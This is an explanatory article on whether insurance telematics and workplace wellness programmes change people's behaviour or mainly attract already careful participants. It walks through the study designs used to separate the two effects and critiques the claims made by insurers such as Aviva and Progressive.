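# Does monitoring change behaviour or only sort people? Evidence from driver telematics and workplace wellness trials

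## How driver monitoring and wellness programmes work

In car insurance, telematics means recording how someone drives and sending the data to someone else. A phone, plug-in device or camera may record speed, braking, phone use, time of day and place. Usage-based insurance sets the price of cover using this record, usually after a voluntary monitoring period of some months. In workplace wellness programmes, employers offer health measurements and questionnaires, follow them with advice or classes, and often pay people to take part. Participants in both kinds of programme often do better than people who stay out, and the organisers tend to credit the programme. The gap could arise because monitoring changes how people drive or live, or because careful people are the ones who sign up.

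### One driver, from sign-up to new price

Progressive, a large US insurer, runs a driver monitoring programme called Snapshot. According to its *Snapshot FAQ*, new customers who sign up get a discount in nearly every state before the company has recorded any trips. They then choose either a phone app or a small device that plugs into the car. The app automatically detects the start of a trip from the phone's speed and the distance covered.

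Progressive's *Snapshot Program Details* defines a hard brake as a loss of about seven miles per hour or more within a second, and a fast start as a gain of about nine. The company also tracks how many minutes a person drives, how many of those fall between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends, and how regular the trips are in timing and length. For app users, it also tracks handheld phone use. Braking, accelerating and phone use are part of how a person drives, but the other measures depend largely on where the person lives and works, so a nurse on weekend night shifts can get a worse result without driving any worse. An insurance industry spokesman told Consumer Reports that the biggest discounts go to low-mileage drivers who avoid rush hour and the night.

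During the monitoring period, drivers get feedback on their driving. The plug-in device beeps at every hard brake, the app reports on each trip, and progress emails arrive regularly. Ebert, McDonald and colleagues explain in *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (2025) that some programmes can send notifications to the phone, while others leave drivers to open the app and look. They put the usual monitoring period at three to six months.

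At renewal, the personal rate replaces the joining discount. It may be lower than the standard rate or, in many states, higher. Progressive's *Snapshot 5.0 At A Glance Flyer*, written for insurance agents, reports that 70% of customers get a discount at renewal and half of all customers get a double-digit one. Under the newest terms, monitoring continues for as long as the policy does, and driving in each period can change the next price. Older versions stopped monitoring after one period.

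A driver who quits Progressive's programme within 45 days loses the joining discount and goes back to the standard rate. If the driver quits later, Progressive prices the renewal on whatever data it has, or adds a surcharge if it has too little. Drivers whose first emails look bad can therefore leave early and lose only the discount, so the drivers who remain may be a more careful group than those who joined.

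### One employee, from blood pressure to yoga class

Researchers designed iThrive, a wellness programme run by the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, so they could study it. It included an on-site health screening, an online questionnaire, and activities such as help with quitting smoking and recreational sports classes, according to *The Impact of a Workplace Wellness Program in Illinois*, a summary by the randomised-trial research centre J-PAL.

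The first two parts are called biometric screening and health risk assessment. A biometric screening is a health examination that measures risk factors such as cholesterol, blood pressure and body mass index. A health risk assessment is a questionnaire about medical history, current health and habits. Both definitions come from *Health Screening and Health Promotion and Wellness Programs*, part of a yearly survey of US employers by KFF, a health policy research organisation. An employee gives a blood sample, fills in the questionnaire, learns which results are high and perhaps signs up for a class. The firm or its insurer may use the answers to steer particular workers towards particular offers.

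Employers usually attach money to completing a health screening rather than to its result. Among large firms that offered a screening in 2024, KFF found that 65% used rewards or penalties to get workers to complete it, but only 14% tied money to the result, such as reaching a cholesterol or weight target. A driver's renewal price, by contrast, does depend on the driving score.

### How many people take part

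In June 2026 the market research company JD Power reported in *Digital Becomes the New Front Door for Auto Insurance Shopping* (2026) that 20% of US car insurance customers had a usage-based policy. The share was 30% among people who had recently shopped for insurance and 34% among those buying from a new insurer. *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026), a news release from Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, reports that one in four US drivers opt in and that every major insurer offers a programme. A survey by LendingTree, a loan and insurance comparison site, found 26% enrolled overall and 40% among the youngest adults.

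The higher survey figure may be too high. LendingTree surveyed a non-random sample of 2,000 people online in April 2026, according to the methodology note in EMARKETER's *High Awareness Is Not Translating Into Telematics Program Enrollment* (2026), and people who answer online surveys may well be more willing than most to put an insurer's app on their phone. A fifth to a quarter of drivers is a fair summary. The share has grown since 2021, when it was 16%, double the share five years before, according to a J.D. Power figure cited by Consumers' Checkbook, a consumer organisation that rates services.

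These percentages describe all drivers or all customers, including some who have never had an offer, so they are not quite the same as uptake, the share of people offered a programme who use it. Still, 78% of LendingTree's respondents knew that such programmes existed, three times as many as had enrolled. Most people who could ask for monitoring have not done so, so participants could differ a lot from everyone else.

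The better figures on wellness programmes cover what employers offer, not how many workers take part. KFF's *Employer Health Benefits 2025 Annual Survey* (2025) found that among firms with 200 or more workers that provide health insurance, 53% also offered the questionnaire, 43% offered the screening, and 83% had a programme for smoking, weight or lifestyle coaching. The shares at smaller firms were 35%, 22% and 56%. J-PAL estimates that about one American worker in three can join a wellness programme.

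### Where AI comes in

A phone in a moving car records its position and acceleration. Software turns these data into driving events, the events into a score and the score into a price, and insurers disclose little about the last two steps. Consumers' Checkbook reviewed the companies' websites and found vague lists of factors with no weights. Some of the inferences are also unreliable. GEICO warns customers that its app cannot tell who is using the phone, so a passenger's scrolling can lower the driver's score. Progressive acknowledges that its technology cannot recognise defensive driving, such as braking for an animal in the road.

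The score is therefore a surrogate measure, recorded in place of the outcome that matters. Hard braking is correlated with crashes, but a driver can brake hard less often without lowering their risk of a crash. Testers at Consumer Reports worried that customers might roll through stop signs to avoid a hard-braking penalty.

Some monitoring systems use cameras, especially in trucks and delivery vans. Image-recognition models detect a phone in the driver's hand or eyes that keep closing, and the system sounds an alert or sends a clip to a manager. Algorithms can also choose what feedback a person gets. In the trial by Ebert and colleagues, one group of drivers worked each week on a single weak point that an algorithm had picked. Language models can write the coaching messages, whereas older programmes used a fixed set of tips. On the wellness side, Business Group on Health's *2026 Employer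 Well-being Strategy Survey* (2026) is meant to help large employers decide how to integrate AI and refine incentives.

Better recognition makes the record more accurate, which immediately makes it easier to tell careful drivers from careless ones. The more accurate record can improve someone's driving only once they hear about it and act on it.

### Selection and the behaviour effect

Selection, or sorting, means differences between participants and other people that would exist without the programme. It is called advantageous selection when the people who join are safer or healthier. The behaviour effect is the change in conduct that the programme causes. Insurance economists discuss it as moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else bears the cost.

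In an invented example, an insurer has 1,000 customers, and 250 of them join its monitoring programme. Over the following year, the 250 have 5 crashes and the other 750 have 45. Participants therefore crash at a third of the rate of the rest, 2 in 100 against 6 in 100. That could be because monitoring made them drive more safely, or because safer drivers were more likely to join.

Suppose the 250 joiners were always cautious and drove exactly as before. Without the programme, the insurer would have seen the same 50 crashes. Now suppose that joiners and non-joiners alike used to crash at a rate of 6 in 100, and that the beeps and the promise of a discount made the joiners more careful. Without the programme, the 1,000 customers would have had 60 crashes, so it prevented 10. The year's claims records are identical in both cases. Choosing between the two explanations requires other information,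 such as how the joiners drove earlier or what happened to similar people who got no offer.

Real programmes probably both change behaviour and sort people, and the sorting doesn't always make a programme look better than it is. Young drivers crash more than middle-aged ones and pay more for insurance, so they have good reason to seek a discount, and LendingTree's 40% figure suggests that many do. An employee with a worrying diagnosis may also be the keenest to attend a class. Comparing participants with everyone else can then hide a real benefit. The *Illinois Workplace Wellness Study* (2016), the public registration of the iThrive trial, gives voluntary participation as one reason why there was so little rigorous evidence about a $6 billion industry, since participants may already differ from non-participants.

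Participants' own reports don't settle whether monitoring changes behaviour. An industry spokeswoman told Consumers' Checkbook that telematics had been shown to improve driving, and cited a survey in which 48% of users reported significant safety-related changes. But those users were volunteers, and the survey cannot show how they would have driven unmonitored.

### Being observed, being told, being paid

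Any effect of monitoring on behaviour can have several causes, and Snapshot combines three of them. A sensor monitors drivers, beeps and emails tell them about their risky driving, and the renewal price rewards them for doing less of it.

The observation effect is the change in behaviour that comes only from knowing one is being watched. It is also called the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where researchers studied workers in the 1920s and 1930s. Feedback gives people information that many of them lack, such as how often they brake hard or what their blood pressure is. Payment gives them a reason to act on information, even if they already had it. Wellness programmes also offer direct help, such as a stop-smoking course, which is neither monitoring nor payment.

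Whether a programme works through monitoring, feedback or payment has practical consequences. If monitoring is enough, an insurer could drop the emails, though the benefit might end when the monitoring does. If the benefit comes from feedback, a phone maker or a road safety charity could provide it free, without involving an insurer or affecting anybody's price. A change that depends on payment presumably lasts about as long as the money or the habit it leaves behind. Insurers sell all three together, so their own data seldom show the effect of each. Experiments can separate some of these effects. Ebert and colleagues monitored one group of drivers without feedback or payment and gave the other groups weekly messages plus up to $100, so observation alone could not explain a difference between the first group and the others.

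### Who needs to know which it is

An insurer can profit from sorting alone. In the first version of the invented example, nobody drove better, but the company learned which 250 customers cost it little. It can offer them a lower price to keep them, and attract similar drivers from competitors that can't identify them. The roads become no safer, because the same people have the same crashes and only the premiums change. The insurer would welcome better driving too, but its business case doesn't depend on it.

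Employers are in a similar position because many pay for their workers' care themselves. Among Americans covered by employer health plans, 71% are in plans of this kind, according to KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026). A programme that attracts healthy job applicants, or persuades healthy staff to stay, can lower such an employer's medical bills without improving anyone's health. But an employer that buys classes and screenings to make its present workforce healthier wastes its money if the programme doesn't change behaviour.

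If monitoring sorts drivers by risk, a regulator can argue that it is fairer because people pay for how they drive rather than for their age or credit record. The regulator can argue that monitoring saves lives only if it changes how people drive, and saving lives is the stronger reason to let insurers collect more data. Consumers' Checkbook reports that California has limited its voluntary programmes to mileage and that New York bars insurers from using the data to raise prices. In July 2026 a bill to allow discounts for good driving behaviour was moving through California's legislature, according to Insurance Journal's *California Bill to Let Insurers to Use Driver Telematics Mulled by Legislature* (2026).

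Drivers give up a good deal of data whether monitoring changes their behaviour or only sorts them. Snapshot collects location, which doesn't affect the score but which Progressive may use to decide whom to insure and on what terms. Consumer Reports found that most of the ten largest insurers reserved the right to consult driving data when they examine a claim. In exchange, drivers who become more careful because of the beeps get some protection from injury, and those who were already careful get a lower bill. Drivers who don't enrol may see their bills rise as the customers who are cheapest to insure leave the common pool.

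## How a study can tell behaviour change from selection

The behaviour effect and selection add up to the gap in claims between monitored drivers and everyone else. Duflo, Glennerster and Kremer (2006), in *Using Randomization in Development Economics Research*, derive the sum for any programme, with textbooks in schools as their example. For a monitoring programme it becomes:

observed gap = effect on participants + selection gap

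Write $J_1$ for the joiners' claim rate while monitored, $J_0$ for the rate the same joiners would have had without monitoring, and $R_0$ for the rate among people who refused. Then

$$J_1 - R_0 = (J_1 - J_0) + (J_0 - R_0)$$

The equation always holds because $J_0$ cancels out. An insurer can get $J_1$ and $R_0$ from its claims records, but it can't observe $J_0$, because nobody can drive the same year both with and without the app.

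Suppose drivers who refuse monitoring make 5 claims per 100 drivers a year, while drivers who join would make 4 without monitoring but make 3 with it. Of the observed gap of 2 claims, 1 comes from changed behaviour and 1 from selection. The insurer could truthfully advertise that monitored drivers claim 40% less often than other customers, although monitoring cut the joiners' claims by only 25%.

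When riskier people join, the selection gap has the opposite sign. If monitoring cut joiners' claims from 7 to 5 and non-joiners also had 5, the observed gap would be zero. Study designs differ mostly in where the researcher gets a stand-in for $J_0$, the claims joiners would have had without monitoring.

### Participants against non-participants

The simplest stand-in is $R_0$, the claim rate of people who stayed out. The British insurer Admiral uses it when it reports that drivers aged 19 and under with a telematics policy claim less often than those without one. Restricting the comparison to teenagers removes some of the age difference. An insurer can also compare people with similar cars and postcodes, but differences it has no data on, such as caution, still affect the result.

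The British government commissioned research on how far such adjustment can go. In *Provision of telematics research*, Tong, Lloyd and colleagues (2015) concluded that insurers' data alone could not show the effect of telematics on young drivers' accidents. Insurers know in detail how far, when and where their telematics customers drive, but know much less about their other customers, so a lower claim rate could simply mean fewer miles. The researchers considered putting unobtrusive recorders in the other customers' cars, but warned that installing a device may itself change how people drive, in which case the comparison group would effectively be monitored too.

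### Before against after

A researcher can instead compare joiners with their own earlier records, so lasting differences between joiners and refusers don't affect the result. This assumes that nothing else changed in the meantime, which is hard to believe of new drivers, who get safer with practice.

People picked out for a bad result tend to do better next time even without practice, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose 1,000 equally good drivers each have a one in ten chance of a bad score in any week because of roadworks, a late appointment or a passenger using the phone. In the first week, about 100 of them score badly, and the insurer sends them a safety video that nobody watches. In the second week, about 90 of those 100 score well. The insurer could report that 90% of its worst drivers improved after receiving advice, even though the advice had no effect.

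Drop-out can also make behaviour appear to change when the people who leave are the ones doing badly. The Australian insurance group Suncorp claimed "real, measurable behaviour change at scale" for a driving challenge run through an app. Suncorp's *AAMI Driving Test reveals tens of thousands improved their driving* reports that 49,872 people entered, but its average scores come from 32,108 active participants, so more than a third of entrants are missing. If the missing entrants were mostly poor drivers who lost interest, the average could rise without anyone driving better.

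### Before against after, with a comparison group

Difference-in-differences measures the change in the joiners' own records and subtracts the change in other people's over the same time. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, applied it to a large US insurer that monitored new customers only during their first six-month policy period. They had no claims data from before the customers arrived, so they compared the monitored period with the periods after the device came off.

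In an invented example, joiners make 3 claims per 100 drivers while monitored and 3.8 afterwards, and refusers go from 5 to 4.8 over the same months. The refusers' fall suggests that everyone's risk dropped by 0.2. If the joiners had kept the device, their rate should therefore have fallen to 2.8, so monitoring reduces claims by 3.8 minus 2.8, or 1 per 100 drivers.

The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without monitoring. Jin and Vasserman checked this by repeating the comparison in later periods, when nobody was monitored, and found no difference between the groups' changes. This supports the assumption but can't show that it held in the first six months.

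Drop-out is another source of selection. In the programme Jin and Vasserman studied, 27% of drivers who started monitoring did not finish. Nearly all of them left during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them their projected discount, and the researchers counted them as unmonitored. The "joiners" are therefore drivers who stayed after seeing their projected discount. If drivers had quit because of crashes, the finishers would have looked too safe while monitored, but only 13 of more than 10,000 claims fell within a week of someone dropping out.

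Their estimate that safer driving under monitoring explains 64% of the first-period gap, and selection the rest, applies only to people who chose to join. It also doesn't separate the effect of being observed from the response to a future discount. If monitoring taught some drivers habits that lasted after the device came off, their claims would have stayed low, and the method would count that benefit as selection.

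### Random assignment

When a lottery decides who gets monitored, the two groups differ on average only in the monitoring. The unmonitored group's claim rate is then a fair estimate of $J_0$, and the selection gap is zero apart from chance. Duflo and colleagues add the condition that one person's treatment must not affect another person's outcome. A father in the comparison group would violate this condition if he drove more gently after hearing alerts from his daughter's app.

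Insurers can't easily force a randomly chosen customer to accept monitoring, but they can recruit people who are willing to be monitored and randomly choose which of them to monitor. In the running example, such a trial would compare 3 claims with 4 and correctly find an effect of 1 claim. It would measure the behaviour effect but not the size of the sorting, because the refusers, with their 5 claims, never entered the trial. Tong and colleagues raised this objection to a trial of telematics insurance, along with the cost and the time it would take.

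### A random offer with a free choice to join

A study can also randomise only the offer. People who get it choose whether to accept, and the researcher compares everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. The difference is the intention-to-treat effect. Including people who turned the programme down makes this effect smaller than the effect on participants but keeps the two groups comparable.

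Bloom (1984), in *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs*, explained how to get from one to the other. Let $u$ be uptake. The average effect of the offer is a weighted average of its effect on those who accept and its effect on those who decline:

$$\text{intention-to-treat effect} = u \times \text{effect on participants} + (1-u) \times \text{effect on decliners}$$

If the offer does nothing to people who decline it, the last term is zero, and dividing by $u$ gives

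$$\text{effect on participants} = \frac{\text{intention-to-treat effect}}{u}$$

If uptake in the running example is 25%, customers with an offer average 4.5 claims per 100, because a quarter claim at 3 and the rest at 5. Customers without an offer average 4.75, because the quarter who would have joined claim at 4 and the rest at 5. The intention-to-treat effect is a reduction of 0.25 claims per 100. Dividing that by the 25% uptake gives the correct effect on those who join, a reduction of 1 claim per 100.

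The same trial also measures the sorting. Decliners in the offered group claim at a rate of 5. Since the lottery made the groups alike, three quarters of the group without an offer would also have declined, and they must claim at 5 too. That group's average is 4.75, so the remaining quarter must claim at 4. This rate is $J_0$, which the insurer couldn't observe.

Comparing the joiners directly with the whole group that got no offer would give too large a gap, 1.75 (3 against 4.75), because the no-offer group, unlike the joiners, includes people who would have refused. *Accounting for “No-Shows” in Randomized Experiments* (2000), workshop notes from MDRC, a US social policy research organisation, warns against this comparison.

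The assumption that an offer doesn't affect people who decline it can fail. A letter offering a safety app might prompt someone to drive more carefully without installing it. People who use the app for a fortnight and then delete it are a common complication, because they count as non-participants but may have changed a little. MDRC advises against the adjustment for such "partial treatments", and for mandatory programmes with sanctions, where even people who stay away may react to the threat. If some people without an offer find the programme anyway, the researcher divides the effect of the offer by the difference in uptake between the two groups. In an example from EGAP's guide *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, 90% of one group and 10% of the other take the treatment, so the divisor is 0.8.

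Low uptake also means the trial needs far more customers. An insurer would need roughly 110,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 4.75 to 4.5 claims per 100, at the usual 5% significance threshold. If it randomised only willing joiners, it would need about 5,300 in each group to detect a drop from 4 to 3.

The iThrive wellness trial in Illinois allowed both kinds of comparison, because 56% of employees offered the programme completed the screening and questionnaire and the rest did not. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif also compared participants with non-participants, as older studies had, and found a saving in medical spending that their estimate from the randomised comparison ruled out.

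### Aviva's figures for new drivers

In June 2026 the insurer Aviva asked the British government to consider making telematics policies compulsory for drivers aged 17 to 24 in their first year. Its evidence is in *Inexperienced drivers more than twice as likely to make a claim*, which compares drivers licensed for less than a year with and without telematics. Between the first three months of the policy and the last three, claims frequency fell by 48% among those with telematics and by 28% among those without. Aviva credits personalised feedback for the difference. Insurance Times (2026) and Recamara's *Aviva calls for mandatory telematics insurance for young drivers* repeated the figures, rounded to 50% and 30%, and Recamara wrote that the data pointed to "a material safety benefit from the technology".

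The comparison resembles a difference-in-differences. If the telematics drivers had improved only as much as the others, they would have ended the year at 72% of their starting rate. They ended at 52%, a little over a quarter lower. This is the most favourable reading of the numbers, and a reduction of that size is decent for a road safety measure.

The comparison for Quotemehappy Connect, Aviva's telematics policy, doesn't quite follow Jin and Vasserman's design because it has no unmonitored period. Customers have to attach the device within days of starting. If being watched made them careful from the first week, the starting rate would already include the benefit and the comparison would miss it. The figures could therefore understate the effect of monitoring, but they could also show a large difference when monitoring has no effect.

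Careful people choosing telematics can't by itself explain the result, because a lasting difference in caution would affect both the start and the end of the year. But the result could arise if the two groups would have improved at different rates anyway. New drivers improve very quickly. The University of Sheffield's *Reducing newly-qualified driver crash risk* cites a Department for Transport study, Cohort II, in which crash risk fell by 40% in the first six months of driving and by 35% in the next six, with no telematics programme involved. The comparison with Aviva's other new drivers accounts for this only if both groups would have improved at the same rate without telematics.

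There are reasons to doubt that the telematics drivers and the comparison drivers were alike. Aviva's *Quotemehappy Connect Car Insurance* promotes the policy to people aged 17 to 29. Recamara reports that drivers aged 17 to 20 save an average of £379 a year with telematics, so the youngest have the strongest reason to choose it. SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute, reports that younger novices start with a higher crash risk than older ones and that their risk falls faster. If the telematics group was younger, it should have improved more even without feedback. The groups may also have differed in time since the driving test. Aviva's category of "0 years licence length" covers both someone who passed yesterday and someone who passed eleven months ago, and the newer driver has much more easy improvement ahead. Recamara also lists parents' influence among the reasons young people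 take out telematics, and an attentive parent may speed up learning with or without an app.

The percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If telematics drivers began at 10 claims per 100 a year and the others at 17, the same fall of 4.8 claims would appear as 48% in one group and 28% in the other. If telematics drivers began at 20 and the others at 10, their rate would still be higher at the end, at 10.4 against 7.2. Aviva published neither the starting rates nor the numbers of drivers and claims. Crashes are rare, so the percentages could rest on few claims and be imprecise. A fall from 40 claims to 21, for example, is 48%, but it is compatible with a true fall of anything from about 11% to 69%.

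Telematics policies also lose drivers, some of whom are removed for driving badly. Under the terms published by Quotemehappy (2022), the insurer cancels a policy after two red weeks in a row, red being the worst of four weekly ratings, or after four separate red weeks in three months. Quotemehappy has since lowered the second limit to three. The insurer also cancels if the driver fails to pair the device, or writes off the car and doesn't attach the device to its replacement in time. Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4774963* describes a dispute over an Aviva policy with a fitted black box. The driver bought cover in October 2022 and lost it in June 2023, after three low-scoring journeys in May, while he had a claim open. Other drivers choose to leave, like the night worker in Financial Ombudsman Service's *Consumer feels he wasn’t given enough information when buying his telematics policy*,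 who cancelled after a warning about his score. Standard policies lose customers too, but they don't remove people for driving badly week by week.

Aviva's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. A fifth of its telematics drivers had at least one red week, and 52% of those had only one, so about one driver in ten had two or more. If all of these drivers lost their policies before the last quarter and had claimed twice as often as the rest, removing them would lower the group's claim rate by 9%, turning an ordinary 28% improvement into one of about 35%. To explain the whole 48% improvement, they would have to claim at nearly five times the rate of the others, which seems too high. However, new drivers probably get more red weeks than the average customer, and the estimate leaves out everyone who quit voluntarily. It also assumes that Aviva counted departing drivers in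 the first quarter's rate, but the company does not say whether it did or whether it tracked only policies that lasted the year.

Cancellations and a steeper learning curve would together be enough to explain the fall in risk. If experience alone would have cut the telematics drivers' risk by 43%, close to the 40% fall in Cohort II over only six months, the same cancellations would bring the fall to 48% with no effect of monitoring. The published figures can't rule out age, time since the test, cancelled policies, unequal starting rates, chance or some mixture of these as the explanation, and they can't rule out a real benefit either.

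The 52% figure, which Aviva presents as drivers improving after personalised advice, is weaker evidence. It covers drivers selected because they had a bad week, so regression to the mean will have made many of them look better. Drivers who quit after one red week can't get a second, and those whose first red week came near the end of the data had little time to get another. Without a group of red-rated drivers who received no advice, it's impossible to tell whether 52% is more than chance would produce.

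Aviva could test whether telematics changes driving by randomly offering some new customers a larger discount for choosing it, then following everyone in both groups for a year, including those whose policies it cancels. Its proposal would need further evidence, because compulsion would bring in people who now refuse telematics, and the effect on participants is not evidence about them. In Britain, Driver2020, a project with over 28,000 learner and novice drivers, found no evidence that offering them telematics or any of four other kinds of help reduced collisions in the first year, according to Road Safety GB's *Research finds voluntary inventions unlikely to succeed at improving young/novice driver safety* (2025).

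## Car insurance monitoring: who signs up and how much safer they drive

Jin and Vasserman studied a programme at a large US insurer that, unlike Aviva's telematics policy, monitored drivers for only one period of up to six months. The customers' claims records continued after monitoring ended. The researchers had records for more than a million customers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016 and could follow the average customer for almost two years.

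### The offer and the people who took it

Jin and Vasserman kept only policies with one driver and one car, so that whoever bought the insurance also did the driving. The average customer was 33, drove a 2006 car and paid $632 every six months. They counted liability claims, which arise when a customer is at least partly to blame for a crash with someone else. People often don't report minor damage to their own cars, but the other party in a collision usually wants to be paid. The average customer makes a liability claim about once every ten years.

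New customers chose whether to join just before they saw their prices. The insurer told them it would look at mileage, night driving, speed and hard braking, but not how each would affect the discount. Joiners got an immediate discount, averaging 4.6% in the three states the researchers examined most closely. The insurer mailed them a device, and they had until the end of the fifth month to record 100 to 150 days of driving. They could look up their trips online, and the device beeped when it recorded something that would count against them. Their renewal discount averaged about 7% and lasted as long as they stayed with the company, though a bad score could mean a surcharge instead.

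Between 10 and 20% of customers finished monitoring, depending on the state and year. The insurer didn't raise prices for people who refused, so they lost only the discount.

### Claims during monitoring and after it

To compare the same people over time, the researchers kept customers who stayed for at least 18 months, which is three policy periods of six months. They then estimated this equation:

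$$C_{it} = \alpha + \tau m_i + \omega\,\text{post}_t + \theta\,(m_i \times \text{post}_t) + x_{it}'\beta + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $C_{it}$ is the number of liability claims that customer $i$ made in period $t$. The indicator $m_i$ equals 1 for customers who finished monitoring and 0 for everyone else, and $\text{post}_t$ equals 0 in the first period and 1 in the next two. The term $x_{it}$ contains the facts the insurer uses to set prices, such as age, car, address and driving record. The error term $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.

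The coefficient $\tau$ measures the gap in claims between finishers and everyone else in the first period, when the finishers had the device. $\omega$ measures how everyone else's claims changed afterwards, and $\theta$ measures how much more the finishers' claims changed. If the device made people drive more carefully, $\theta$ should be positive, because finishers' claims would rise once it was removed.

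In the simplest version, which leaves out $x_{it}$, the rounded estimates give these rates:

| Liability claims per 1,000 drivers in six months | First period | Later periods | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished monitoring | 32 | 39 | +7 |
| Everyone else | 45 | 44 | −1 |

The finishers' claims rose by 7 per 1,000 drivers while everyone else's fell by 1, so $\theta$ is 8 claims per 1,000. After adjusting for customers' characteristics and the cover they bought, $\theta$ is 9 per 1,000, or 0.009 claims per driver. The standard error is about 1 claim per 1,000, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

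Without monitoring, the finishers would have made about 39 claims per 1,000, so 9 fewer is a reduction of 23%. The better-known figure of 30% is a projection for monitoring that lasts the whole six months. The device recorded for an average of 142 days out of about 182. If every monitored day prevents the same number of claims, full monitoring would prevent 9 × 182/142, or about 11.5 per 1,000, which is about 30% of 39. The researchers also compared people who had the device for different lengths of time, often because of a fault or a late delivery, and again got about 30%.

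They ran placebo tests on the later, unmonitored periods, pretending that monitoring had ended six, twelve or eighteen months later than it did. The estimates of $\theta$ were −1, 0 and −1 claims per 1,000, all of which could be due to chance.

### How much of the gap is sorting

In the first period, finishers made 14 fewer claims per 1,000 than otherwise similar customers. Monitoring accounts for 9 of the 14 (64%) and selection for the other 5. The placebo regressions provide a rough check on the selection estimate because they compare the two groups when neither has a device. In those periods, finishers made 4 to 5 fewer claims per 1,000, which is consistent with the estimate.

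The 64% is imprecise, so "more than half" is a safer summary. In the regression that produced the 9, the first-period gap is 12 rather than 14, which would make the behavioural share 75%. The 9 and the 14 also each have a standard error of about 1. If the two estimates are independent, the share could plausibly lie between about half and four fifths.

When the researchers accounted for the insurer's usual data, such as age, car, credit history and past accidents, the first-period difference shrank only from 13 claims to 12. The finishers differed mostly in something the insurer couldn't previously see, perhaps how closely they follow the car in front.

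It is harder to tell how much safer the joiners were to begin with. In the later periods in the table, finishers were 11% below everyone else (39 against 44). But when Jin and Vasserman plotted claims in the period straight after monitoring, finishers were 22% below drivers who had opted out, and a separate economic model gave 21%. The regression leaves out anyone who left the insurer within 18 months, which may explain some of the difference. If the larger figure is closer to the truth, sorting could matter more than the 64% suggests, unless the gap during monitoring was also larger in that group.

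### What a score predicts once the device is gone

The insurer scored each driver who finished monitoring, and the scores still predicted claims after monitoring stopped. The researchers divided these drivers into five groups by score. In the next six months, the best-scoring group had 60% fewer claims than the people who had opted out. The worst-scoring group had 40% more, so many bad drivers volunteered even though volunteers were safer on average. A score one standard deviation worse than average was associated with 29% more claims at the first renewal.

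Differences between drivers persisted during monitoring, which is a little surprising because the drivers knew about the device, had reason to behave, and didn't drive as they usually did. A driver who usually brakes late probably still brakes later than others when trying to be careful. Jin (2023) later found the same kind of stability among drivers for a ride-hailing company in *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention*. Differences between those drivers account for 68% of the total variation in how much they handle their phones at the wheel.

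Over a few months, past claims are a much poorer guide to a driver's risk than the monitoring score. Around 95 in 100 customers make no liability claim in a given six months, whether they drive well or badly, so a clean record over that time means little. Hard braking and late-night trips happen often enough to tell drivers apart quickly. The score remained about as informative when the researchers added recent claims to their prediction.

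Some of what looks like sorting could be good habits that drivers learned during monitoring and kept. Jin and Vasserman looked for this using customers' earlier speeding violations and found no clear sign of it, but they couldn't rule it out.

### What the insurer gains, and who else does

The insurer makes money from the scores because its competitors don't have them. Jin and Vasserman give the example of a driver every insurer would charge $100. If monitoring reveals that this driver is 30% safer than expected, the insurer with the data can offer a discount much smaller than $30 and still expect to keep the customer. In practice, finishers who got a discount were less likely than unmonitored customers to leave over price. Finishers who got a surcharge or no discount were more likely to leave, which may be why the insurer rarely imposed surcharges.

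To put a value on the programme, the researchers simulated the same market without it. They assumed that monitoring a driver costs the insurer $35. The results, averaged over all customers including those who refuse, are in dollars per customer per year:

- Customers gain $11.6, about 1.5% of their premium.
- The insurer gains $7.9, which raises its profit by nearly a quarter.
- Competing insurers lose $6.2, because the monitoring insurer takes some of their safest customers.

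The total gain was $13.3, but it fell to $4.8 when the researchers assumed that monitoring didn't change anyone's driving. So about 64% of the gain comes from safer driving. The behavioural share of the claims gap is about the same, but only by coincidence. Better sorting on its own adds little, mainly because car insurance is compulsory. In some markets, low-risk people go without insurance when the price is too high for them, and better information brings them back. Here everyone already has a policy, and monitoring raised the amount of cover people bought by only 0.28%.

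The $13.3 probably understates the value of safer driving because it reflects only costs to insurers and their customers. Jin notes in the later paper that US car insurers paid $196 billion in claims in 2011, while crashes cost more than $1 trillion in total. Most of the benefit of preventing a crash goes to people outside the insurer's accounts.

Jin and Vasserman also simulated a rule that would force the insurer to share its monitoring data with competitors, and concluded that customers would be worse off. They reasoned that competitors would use the scores to poach safe drivers, so the insurer would spend less on persuading people to join. But they compared this rule with the prices that would maximise the insurer's profit, not the prices it actually charged. At the profit-maximising prices, the insurer would raise its joining discount from 4.6% to 22.1%, and customers would be $4.7 a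 year better off than they actually were. With compulsory sharing, the discount would be 8.3% and customers would be $2.2 a year better off than they were. Sharing would therefore hurt customers only if the insurer would otherwise have offered the larger discount.

### Why most customers refuse

Few drivers join, even though a typical driver could save money by doing so. To explain this, Jin and Vasserman built a model of insurance choice that estimates the monetary value of joining for each customer. It includes the joining discount, the likely renewal discount, the lower chance of a crash during monitoring and the risk of a bad score. They then estimated how much customers must dislike monitoring for the model to match the share of eligible customers who finished monitoring in the three states, roughly 15%.

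On average, customers dislike being monitored as much as they would dislike losing $93, or 12% of a year's premium. For half of them, the figure is between $80 and $105. Safer drivers dislike monitoring less than risky ones do, perhaps because they have less to change, and this draws even more of them into the programme. The figure is also somewhat lower for older and better-educated customers and for those with newer cars.

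In the model, the $93 includes everything that keeps customers from signing up, such as the bother of installing a device, the effort of driving carefully and misunderstanding of the offer. It therefore doesn't measure how much people value their privacy. Customers of this insurer passed up other savings too. They stayed even though they could have saved an average of $284 a year by switching to a competitor.

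The $93 estimate could be too low because the model assumes customers look only a year ahead, while the renewal discount lasts for as long as they stay. If customers do consider the later years, their dislike of monitoring must be greater than $93 to explain why they refuse. The model also assumes that customers have a reasonable idea of the discount they would get. If some refuse because they expect a poor score without good reason, the model would count their pessimism as dislike of monitoring.

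Because many safe drivers refuse monitoring, people who stay out face a smaller surcharge. If every safe driver joined, insurers could treat a refusal as a sign of bad driving and charge accordingly. In the simulation, the most profitable surcharge for refusing is only 2.7%.

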